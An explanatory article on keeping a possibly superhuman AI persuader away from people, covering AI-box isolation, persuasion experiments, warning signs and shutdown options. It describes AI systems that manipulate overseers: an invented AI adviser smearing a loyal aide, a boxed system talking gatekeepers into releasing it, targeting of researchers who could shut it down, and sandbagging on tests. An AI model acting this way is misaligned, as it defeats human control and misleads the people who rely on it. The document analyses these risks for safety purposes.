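# Keeping a possibly superhuman persuader away from people: shutdown, isolation and testing before first contact

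## The argument for withholding contact

Withholding contact is a proposed safety measure for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The developer keeps people from talking with a new AI system, and in stricter versions from reading any of its output, until tests have shown how well it can change people's minds. The proposal concerns systems that may be capable of superhuman persuasion, which means changing people's beliefs or actions more than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. In the most extreme form, called shutdown before interaction, the developer switches the system off before anyone has read its output or spoken with it. A milder form is a no-contact period, a time after training when only automated tests exchange messages with the system.

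The proposal comes from an older debate about how to confine a machine more intelligent than its makers. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk from the same year in which Chalmers suggested creating such machines inside simulated worlds, cutting off all input from outside and going slowly. The developers could watch the simulation, but the minds inside it should never learn how the developers reacted, because they could use that information to persuade the developers to let them out.

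An AI box isolates an AI system, leaving it only a few restricted channels to the outside, such as a text terminal. A gatekeeper is a person who talks to the boxed system and has the power to release it. An oracle is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, *Thinking inside the box*), and the argument for withholding contact is largely about the answers. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, says that a well-designed box could close off every physical route of escape but would still leave social engineering, the security term for tricking or talking people into things they should not do. He considers social engineering an oracle's most dangerous tool.

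### The premises

No single author sets out the case in exactly the following form, but the steps run through much of the writing on the subject.

1. Nobody knows what a new system can do until someone tests it.
2. Persuasion is one of the abilities it may have.
3. A conversation is itself a way of acting on the world.
4. A manipulated person may not notice the manipulation.
5. Some of the decisions that result are irreversible.
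6. Therefore assessment of the system's persuasive ability should come before people's contact with it.

Ordinary software also has to be tested because people cannot predict everything it will do. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warn that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, could emerge unexpectedly from a design for a narrower task. Its makers would then be running the experiment without suitable safeguards. They also warn that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Persuasion is a clear example, since the obvious way to find out whether a system can talk people into things is to let it try.

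A system may be able to persuade people even if its developer never trained it to. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that superhuman persuasion and general reasoning come as a package, much as a system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The site uses the comparison to argue that a superhuman persuader would have other dangerous abilities too. The reverse inference gives a reason to expect some persuasive skill in any system that reasons well. That reason is weaker, because convincing a particular listener also takes knowledge of the listener, which skill at mathematics does not supply. But it still supports the premise, which is only that the system may have the ability.

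A system that can only produce text can still affect the world through its readers, who can move money, install software, dismiss colleagues and vote. Armstrong thinks an advanced oracle could guess each person's weaknesses and exploit rivalries inside an institution. Even an altruistic gatekeeper would be vulnerable, because the system could offer a world without poverty or disease.

Manipulation, a narrower term than persuasion, is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement rather than by giving reasons they could endorse. A doctor who shows a patient the evidence for an operation is persuading them, but getting the same consent by keeping quiet about the alternatives would be manipulation. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from an experiment that records only how far opinions moved.

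The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* explains why a victim might not notice being manipulated, and suggests that the usual picture of a salesman at work is misleading. In its main example, a politician has an AI adviser whose surprising advice keeps turning out right, and ignoring it once cost the state $40 million in emergency repairs. The AI then falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff mentions the adviser's absences, a think tank publishes graphs of the adviser's past misjudgements, and constituents write in, all of which traces back in some way to the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest of it, and the false claim looks like the true ones around it. The essay suggests that such a system often would not have to lie, because it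 could select some evidence and ignore the rest.

The scenario is invented, and it assumes a system that is already trying to deceive. People may also grow warier with practice. Import AI (2025) describes an experiment whose participants became less persuaded by a language model as the rounds went on, possibly because they had learned to recognise its style, even if they did not realise it was a machine. Politicians already deal with human experts who know far more than they do, and they do not believe everything they hear. This is less reassuring if they can no longer follow the reasoning or find a rival expert who can.

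What a person does because of a conversation can usually be undone the next day. Exceptions include giving a system access to the outside world, after which copies of it may exist beyond anyone's reach, and coming to depend on it so heavily that nobody dares switch it off. Even short-lived persuasion can lead to such a decision. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that a persuader need not convince anyone permanently in one sitting, as long as people trust it above other advisers and come back before the effect wears off. Irreversibility therefore matters most for the few people who can release a system or change its safeguards, and much less for someone asking about a recipe.

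Malice is not among the premises. A well-meaning system that had reached a wrong conclusion could argue for it just as effectively.

Much of this reasoning would also apply to other dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in computer security. Persuasion differs because the people who must judge the danger are themselves its targets. An examiner can run a hacking test on a sealed computer and read the results afterwards with her judgement intact. If she spends a day talking to a suspected manipulator and comes away reassured, her report has little value, because a harmless system and a very skilled manipulator would both have left that impression. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmless system would have a 95% chance of reassuring her and a manipulative one a 90% chance. A developer should then multiply the odds that the system is harmless by 95/90, or about 1.06, which would raise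 50% confidence to about 51%. Concealment can spoil a hacking test as well, since Babcock and colleagues expect any system that knows it is under test to want to pass, but in that case the examiner can at least trust her own reading of the evidence.

### How strong a persuader the argument supposes

Disputes about superhuman persuasion often go wrong because the two sides have different abilities in mind.

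The most modest claim is that a system persuades people better than human experts do on average. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) provides evidence for this, reporting experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans. But an average can rise through small shifts in many people, without any of them doing something they would have refused to do the day before.

A stronger claim is that a system can win over a guard who knows it may be lying and whose task is to resist it. *Risks from AI persuasion* offers a usable test of something close to this. A person from a modern industrial society is told that they will be talking to an AI with a simulated face, that it can fabricate realistic images and video, and that it may be trying to manipulate them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The system passes if, about half the time, the person ends up trusting it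 more than other sources of information and would keep choosing it for the next few days.

The essay dates from the time of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It gives a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI became capable of long-range strategic planning, and describes the number as very made-up. One reason for doubt is that ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly, so evolution should have left people with few easily exploited weaknesses. States have also tried to develop extreme techniques of manipulation without much success, and political canvassing seems to have small effects. But friends and spouses probably influence people a good deal more, and the main thing human persuaders lack is personal time with each target. An AI system would have as much of that time as people allowed.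 The test also differs somewhat from the guard's situation, because a gatekeeper could trust everything a system says and still refuse to open the box. Even so, human players in role-playing games have sometimes talked gatekeepers out of that refusal.

The most extreme claim is that a system could control almost anyone in a few words. Nobody has demonstrated anything like this. It would require an input that acts on judgement as an optical illusion acts on sight, working on nearly every mind whatever the person believes or wants, and the evolutionary argument is strongest against that kind of input. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a weaker claim, that a powerful AI with many routes to people could get most of them to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a trusted adviser. It explicitly does not claim that the AI could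 convince them that 1+1=3.

The premises differ in how strong a persuader they presuppose.

| Premise | Weakest claim that supports it |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows a new system's abilities before testing | None of the three; it holds for any new system |
| Superhuman persuasion may be among those abilities | Better than experts on average |
| A conversation acts on the world | None of the three; ordinary human persuasion is enough |
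| A manipulated person may not notice | For trusting users, the skill of a human confidence trickster; for trained examiners, the ability to win over a forewarned guard |
| Some resulting decisions are irreversible | For release from a box, the ability to win over a forewarned guard; for an election, better than experts on average |

The precautions a developer can justify depend on how persuasive the system might be. If it only beats experts on average, the developer has reason to test it before the public talks to it, but little reason to keep trained staff away. Keeping trained staff away makes sense if the system might persuade even a guard who has been warned about it. Shutting it down before anyone reads its output is hard to justify unless a few words might be enough to persuade someone, or the developer distrusts every form of restricted contact. Average results are therefore not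 enough to support shutdown, and rejecting the few-words claim does not refute the case for testing or isolation.

### What counts as contact

Taken literally, "before any interaction" means a time long before a developer finishes training a present-day language model. Training begins with predicting text from a very large collection of human writing, which already breaks the condition of no outside input that *the leakproof singularity* records. Researchers read samples during training to check whether it is working. Paid raters compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers then test the result, and employees may start using it in their own work (internal deployment) before the public sees it.

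Withholding contact can mean several things. On the strictest reading, nobody sees any output at any stage, so the developer has to replace human raters with automated graders. On a looser reading, people can see earlier and weaker versions, but the finished model goes through a no-contact period. This assumes that persuasive ability does not jump between inspections. On an even looser reading, a few trained staff may talk to the model while other employees and the public wait. The strictest reading would change how companies train models, while the others would mostly change the timetable.

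Raters are a special case because their feedback also trains the model. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations in a deliberate effort to train a persuasive model. People would report their opinions after each conversation, and each report would be a training signal. Companies could also make models more persuasive without intending to, since the paper argues that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

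Contact can be direct or indirect. In direct contact, a person and the system exchange messages, and the system can adjust to each reply. In indirect contact, a person reads something the system has produced or shaped, such as an activity log, code, a test report or a colleague's summary, without replying. Babcock and colleagues suggest that developers should not allow an untrusted system two-way conversation past some level of intelligence, and that past a higher level they should handle even log files and performance figures with great care.

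Indirect contact is less risky mainly because the system gets no feedback, so it cannot change its approach when a reader hesitates. But the separation is rarely complete. A researcher who reads a log and then changes the next test has in effect replied to the system, and many such rounds amount to a slow conversation. The risk also depends on what people read, since a pass rate leaves little room for persuasion while a system's written explanation of its own behaviour leaves plenty. Partly for this reason, Babcock and colleagues want logs kept outside the system's direct control, so that programmers see the computation that took place rather than what the system selects for them. Avoiding direct use of the system also gives people little protection. In the story of the politician and the disloyal adviser, some of the influence came through a chief of staff and a think tank, so it would have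 reached even an official who had never opened a chat window.

### The personal version

A much weaker form of the precaution requires nothing from developers. A post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk, urged readers to reduce their direct use of chatbots and other text-based AI if they could, to protect their sanity. The author cited cases in which chatbots appeared to have induced psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, but conceded that there was only weak evidence that the chatbots were trying to do so. The author expected superhuman persuasion within the decade, perhaps within two years, after which a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, might target the researchers most likely to switch it off.

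The post's rule of thumb was that the longer people spend arguing with someone, the more influence that person gains over them. The author's grandparents had publicly committed to not buying a timeshare, but they accepted a free holiday that required them to spend a few hours with a salesman, and they fell for the scheme. The author granted that careful habits would achieve nothing against a full superintelligence, and meant them for a world in which AI improves slowly enough for habits to help.

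The simplest reply was that chatbots are too useful to avoid. One reader found the case reasonable but still could not imagine spending no time with them. Others thought the known cases were accidents, because a model that matches its user's mood and plays whatever part the conversation suggests can feed a delusion without any intent to, and companies have no obvious commercial interest in driving their customers mad. The author answered that the main worry was deliberate targeting of individuals. Another commenter compared chatbots to Ouija boards, which also frighten some users, and advised anyone in distress to stop using chatbots. Someone else asked how a system that forgets each conversation could wear anyone down over weeks, while noting that some products do remember. One reader thought the danger was confined to a narrow window, when an AI could attack its users' minds in a chat but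 could not reach them any other way.

The usefulness reply doesn't settle the factual question, but it is probably a good prediction of what people will do. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a competitive reason for the same prediction, because people who distrust a very capable adviser work more slowly and may lose out to those who trust it. The rule about time has less support than the timeshare story suggests, because the effect declined in the experiment that Import AI described. Readers who give up chatbots protect only themselves, and the people who can release a system or alter its safeguards may still talk to it all day.

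## Judging whether a system might be superhuman at persuasion

A developer has to decide whether to keep people away from a new system before anyone has talked to it, so the decision must rest on indirect evidence. The developer can look at how similar systems have affected people, how it trained this one, and the results of automatic tests. The evidence about similar systems has grown quickly. In 2025, Import AI headlined its report of a quiz experiment "Superpersuasion is here", and within a year researchers had set AI systems against champion debaters. All of this work tests the most modest claim about superhuman persuasion, that AI beats skilled people on average, and is only indirect evidence of whether a system could win over a guard.

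### Contests with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered each experiment, recording its design before collecting the data. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, and AISI funded the work.

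In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly connected them to an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which, for a typed conversation of two to ten turns. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuasive effect is the average change in agreement caused by a conversation, compared with a control conversation, in percentage points.

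The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat them.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 paid online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
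| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters trailed AI by 4.6 points, even though they included four world champions and eleven continental champions. They had also voted on which policy proposals everyone would argue about and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a larger bonus for each conversation the greater their effect was relative to AI's.

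The researchers coached the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's 4.6-point lead comes from pooling the AI results of three experiments. The 4.1-point gap after coaching should instead be compared with the 6.0 points by which the debaters had trailed the AI systems in their own experiment before coaching.

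An average can hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's. The highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below AI's. AI also persuaded more people to switch sides. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. These participants didn't necessarily hold strong views to begin with, since moving from 45 to 55 on the scale counts as switching sides.

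The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a control conversation did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave were more generous. This is better evidence than an opinion scale because participants gave up money they could have kept. But the sum was small, and they had only just received it.

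### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI had a large advantage in throughput, which is how much text a persuader delivers and how fast. It wrote 294 words per message on average and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to aim for the debaters' average message length and speed.

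The delay was easy to impose, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. Let *E* be the debaters' average message length, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the planned conversations already collected. The next day's target was

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose that *E* is 50 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations. The target becomes (50 − 30) / 0.5, or 40 words, which would bring the final average back to 50. The slowed models actually averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

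Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI had just as many turns as those with the fast one, so shorter conversations do not explain the result. Clark, who called the overall findings definitive, described such constraints as artificial. That is true for anyone using an ordinary chatbot, but a developer testing a new system can set the length and delay of its messages. An estimate of a system's persuasiveness therefore has to account for the channel it will use.

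Hackenburg and colleagues think that throughput matters because it lets AI make more claims. An automatic fact-checking system counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation for the fast AI and about 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation, because slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of feeling understood by only about 7. More claims might persuade because each adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments do not show which of these is right.

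The number of claims does not explain one comparison well. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI would have won, so the debaters must have made up the difference in some other way. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims independently of length and speed. The number of claims therefore probably explains much of AI's lead over people, but not everything about persuasion.

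### Why size is a poor trigger

A trigger based on a model's size would be convenient, because a developer knows the size before anyone talks to the model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how well size predicts persuasiveness, using 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults.

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Among models that they gave identical further training, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.83 points in persuasive effect. Among models that companies had finished with their own private methods, they found no reliable relationship between computation and persuasive effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.76 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 10.51, although GPT-4.5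 was probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model of the same size, by 3.5 points, more than the 3.19 points the researchers projected from a hundredfold increase in computation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that persuasiveness also rises with size among company models, a stronger claim than the study's results support.

Further training can make up for a model's small size. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would shift the listener's view. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the most promising. This raised Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In Hackenburg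 and Margetts (2025), *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg says that developers can tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive ones.

However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so a large model was selecting the small model's replies. When the researchers instead trained the small and large open models directly on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, persuasion did not improve significantly. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) provides better evidence that a small model can acquire the skill itself. Cheng and You trained small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and reported significantly higher persuasion gains. But they measured those gains in environments they built from records of people persuading each other,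 and success there may not carry over fully to live conversation.

Even with that qualification, a rule based on size would miss a small model with a good selector attached, and it would treat both versions of GPT-4o alike. The second failure matters more to a large developer because each round of later training can change a model's persuasive ability after an earlier version has passed its tests.

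The same experiments cast doubt on two other popular warning signs, knowledge of personal details about the target and use of psychological techniques. Adding personal details raised the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. Psychological techniques also helped little, and instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than a plain instruction to supply facts and evidence.

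In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more than its message did. That means one short message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A developer who suspects that a system is highly persuasive therefore cannot treat its written reports as harmless just because nobody replies to them.

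### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors contacted their participants again. 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same proposals a second time, a median of 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new £1 gift after about four and a half months. They did not preregister the follow-up, and it covers fewer people than the original experiments, but participants who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human returned at similar rates.

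In the earlier *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and topics, so their results can't be read as a single curve of decline, but most of the effect seems to disappear within a year.

This is reassuring for elections, unless people talk to the same system repeatedly, which neither study tested. It is not very reassuring for an irreversible decision such as a release. The rate of decay over hours or days would show whether a compulsory wait between a conversation and a decision could help, but the follow-ups began far too late to measure it.

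### From survey participants to guards

The participants had little reason to resist persuasion. They had signed up for paid surveys, they did not know whether they were talking to a machine, and moving a slider on a policy question had no consequences for them. A gatekeeper knows what she is talking to, has been hired to refuse, and would have to explain a release to her colleagues. If her willingness to release the system rose 13 points on an opinion scale, from 2 to 15, she would still refuse, so a 13-point shift does not mean a 13% chance of release.

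The quiz experiment comes a little closer to the guard's situation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online and paid some of them for correct answers to trivia questions, optical illusions and forecasts. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its help might be worthless. When the persuader pushed the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Claude kept this advantage despite the payment and the general warning. Still, the quiz takers avoided the wrong answer more often than not, and they would have gotten some questions wrong anyway.

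The experiment still differs from a guard's position in an important way. Quiz takers who do not know the answer have to guess if they ignore the persuader, whereas a guard can refuse. Her hardest cases are those where refusing also seems dangerous, such as when the system claims to have found a cure that people need this week.

The experiments may also understate what a determined system could do, because they were minutes-long conversations between strangers, and the models were ordinary commercial products instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025, from the best combinations of model, instructions and tuning in their data, that a system built for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who started out disagreeing. That estimate is still for single conversations about politics, and no published estimate covers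 a system that can talk to the same guard every day for six months.

### The trusted adviser

The argument for greater danger is that experiments of this kind study the wrong sort of persuasion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the main danger is an adviser people have good reason to trust because of its record. The essay lists what shapes a person's beliefs: how useful the source has been before, what friends and authorities think, how often the claim comes up, whether believing it benefits the person, whether it fits their identity, what evidence they see, and how hard they try to find the truth. An AI adviser that also works for the person's colleagues can affect nearly all of these. According to the essay, a determined effort to check claims is the hardest of these to exploit, but few busy officials are likely to make one.

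The essay then answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to matter. The essay replies that they have already adopted it, citing the US Defense Secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The second is that people resist beliefs they have a reason to reject. The essay replies that someone who profits from an adviser's accuracy has a reason to believe the adviser whatever it claims, and that the adviser can usually frame a request as being in the person's interest. The third is that the truth will come out. The essay points to tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe despite efforts to correct them, and adds that an AI that summarises the news for its users can keep corrections from reaching them.

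The tobacco example supports the second reply better than the third. The executives had a great deal of money at stake, so their case shows that people can hold on to a profitable belief, but not that they fail to notice when a trusted source misleads them against their own interests. By contrast, a politician about to dismiss a loyal adviser on false grounds has a strong interest in learning the truth.

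The essay doubts that rival AI systems can be relied on to expose one another's lies, because they might cooperate or never see the relevant conversations. Even if two systems argued in front of an official, she might pick a favourite or attribute the disagreement to error. The essay recommends placing systems with conflicting goals where they can check each other, and keeping a single system from sharing a large memory across a government. Both measures would make it harder for one AI to supply all the apparently independent sources behind a false claim.

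Some experimental results support the idea that an adviser can persuade people by selecting the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that their partner had lied. In the *Science* study, explicitly telling a large model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. A system can therefore persuade without lying, and its listeners would probably not notice if it did lie.

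The quiz takers' growing wariness is evidence on the other side. Liu and colleagues connect it with people discovering that Claude was unreliable, but Claude was trying to mislead them on about half the questions. An adviser that was honest in 99 cases out of 100 would give its users far less reason to grow suspicious, and it could save the deception for a decision that mattered. The quiz therefore shows that people learn to discount what a frequent liar tells them, which is much easier than what the politician would have to learn.

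A system like this might need to persuade only one person, such as the head of an AI company, a minister or the engineer who can change a safeguard, rather than the public. If any one of *n* people could release a system, and each had an independent chance *q* of giving in, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With an invented *q* of 1%, that comes to about 10% for ten people and 63% for a hundred. The arrangement is dangerous even though the average person in this example is very hard to persuade, because the system can look for the exception.

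Still, the trusted-adviser argument gives only limited support for keeping a new system away from people. A new system has no record of good advice, and it would have to talk to people for weeks or months to build one. The argument is mostly a reason to keep watching a system once people are using it. It applies from the first day only if the system inherits trust from an earlier version, as it might when a company upgrades an assistant its staff already rely on.

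### The sceptical case

Sceptics argue that evolution weeded out people who were easy to manipulate, and that the same pressure should have made people good at persuading each other. There was no comparable pressure to be good at higher mathematics, so a machine might surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at changing minds. Persuasion is also slower to train, because developers can check a proof or run a program in seconds but may wait weeks to learn whether someone has truly changed their view.

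The 2026 results count against the prediction, at least for typed conversation. They weaken the reasoning behind it less, because AI won mainly by writing a great deal very quickly, which people did not evolve to do or to face. When it had to write at human speed, it only matched the best-prepared debaters.

Another objection is that words are a small part of persuasion. Cult leaders have used isolation, drugs and fear, and the effect of a sentence depends on whether it comes from a trusted friend, a large angry man or a machine. A human's standing and warmth might matter more in speech or face to face than on a screen. That is plausible, though participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. A system could also use generated voices and video, or persuade a charismatic person to speak for it.

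People also differ. In the quiz, individuals went along with Claude between 10% and 100% of the time. People and societies can also adapt, so a trick that works in January may be common knowledge by June. A system has incomplete information about its listener, and more computing power does not supply the missing facts. Someone might easily buy a $50 product on a machine's advice, but it is hard to imagine them abandoning a deeply held value after reading a few messages. These are strong arguments against the idea that a few words could control almost anyone. They are weaker against the trusted adviser, which would have time to learn about its user. Variation between people can even help a system that needs only one of them to give in.

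The last sceptical argument is that persuasion takes more attention than most people will give a chatbot. Few people want a long discussion of housing policy with one, and hardly anyone outside a paid study will read 37 factual claims about it. AISI's evidence suggests that wider effects have so far been mild. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had researched election topics with AI in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, people who looked up political issues with AI were about as well informed afterwards as people who searched the internet. Neither finding concerns a system that was trying to mislead anyone. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer's own staff, because their job is to read what the model writes and keep talking to it.

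### Signs that could trigger the precaution

Developers need to agree on which sign or signs mean that people should be kept away from a system. They face the same question when they set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they promise in advance to add safeguards or stop.

A developer has reason to suspect a model if its training rewarded it for changing people's opinions or winning their approval, and the developer knows this before anyone talks to the model. But training for persuasion sometimes fails to make a model more persuasive, as it did when researchers had models imitate thousands of successful conversations. A model can also become more persuasive without such training. GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive between two versions, and outsiders cannot see what in its training caused the change.

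One sign is a large jump in general ability, since a model that reasons much better than its predecessor may also argue better. This sign would flag a system that had learned persuasion without anyone intending it. It would also flag a model that had improved only at mathematics or programming, and it would miss a modest model made persuasive by a good reward model.

Dense factual argument is one possible sign. A program can count the claims in a model's replies to simulated users, so no person has to read them. High counts were associated with greater persuasion in both large studies. But a good reference assistant would also make many claims, so false alarms would be common. Counting claims would also miss an adviser that relied on a few true facts and left out the rest.

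*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can take part in and win full competitive policy debates. Expert coaches prefer its arguments and evidence to human ones. The system may be superpersuasive, but these results do not show that it changes ordinary listeners' minds, because competitive debate has its own rules about evidence and argument, and a coach can admire a case without believing it. A system could also fail at formal debate and still be very good at reassuring a tired employee.

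*Victory over human experts in an experiment* is the most direct evidence of superhuman persuasion, but nobody can collect it on the new model without exposing people to it, so a developer would have to use results from an earlier version. Commercial models had already beaten elite debaters by early 2026, so such a victory no longer distinguishes the rare model that should not talk even to trained staff. An experiment can also give false reassurance, because a system limited to 55 words a message would look no better than a good human.

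One sign that a system might be superhuman at persuasion is a change in the people around it. Staff might begin to argue for fewer restrictions, trust the system over their colleagues, or resist switching it off. They might also be right, since a safe and useful system would earn the same loyalty. This sign appears only after contact has begun, and it will not appear if the system influences people without their noticing.

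Automated persuasion tests with simulated listeners instead of people could provide further evidence. A high score is a good reason for caution, but a low score is harder to interpret because a model might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could do this when instructed to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models reasoning about underperforming on their own initiative. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and behaved differently. This result is reassuring about the models of 2025, but the search could detect only reasoning that a model had written out.

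Any one sign is weaker evidence of danger when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 1,000 new models could win over a forewarned guard, and that a sign appears in 9 of those 10 and in 198 of the 990 others, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Of the 207 models with the sign, only 9, or about 4%, are dangerous. Seeing a second sign with the same error rates would raise the figure to about 17% if the two were independent, but they probably would not be, because a generally more capable model would tend to show several signs at once. A developer who sees one sign has good reason to run more tests before letting people interact with the model, but should expect most of the models it holds back to be harmless.

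## Choosing between shutdown, isolation and ordinary testing

A developer who suspects that a new system is a very strong persuader can switch it off, run automatic tests first, or carry on as usual. The developer could also have stopped before training. If it switches the system off, it can either keep the system or destroy it. These options differ in whom they protect, what the developer learns and how easily it can change its mind.

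### The options from strictest to loosest

A trained model is mainly a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input into output. The model cannot talk to anyone unless a computer is running it.

| Option | Who is protected | What the developer learns | What remains reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not train the system | Everyone | Nothing about this system | Everything, since training can start later |
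| Shut it down unread and delete it | Everyone, unless someone trains it again | Only what the training records show | Nothing, except by paying for the training again |
| Shut it down and store the weights | Everyone, as long as nobody steals or runs the file | Nothing yet | Everything, since the developer can still test or delete it |
| Run it under automated tests only | People who would have talked to it, but not those who read the results | How it behaves without people | The developer can still shut it down, unless it has escaped |
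| Allow restricted contact | The public and most staff | How it behaves with a few real people | The contact can end, but its effect on those people may last |
| Test it as usual | Nobody, beyond the ordinary safeguards | The most | The least |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for the strictest option worldwide. Once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. The paper recommends conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Under such limits, a single developer worried about persuasion would have to give up many harmless systems to avoid training a dangerous one, because size is a poor guide to persuasiveness.

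Deleting a system protects against theft and against the developer's own second thoughts, but the same staff could still train a similar one from the same data. If the developer stores the weights, someone could steal or run them, but the developer can wait for a better test. Storage is therefore usually the better form of shutdown. Deletion makes sense mainly when the developer doubts that it can guard the weights or stick to its decision to shut the system down.

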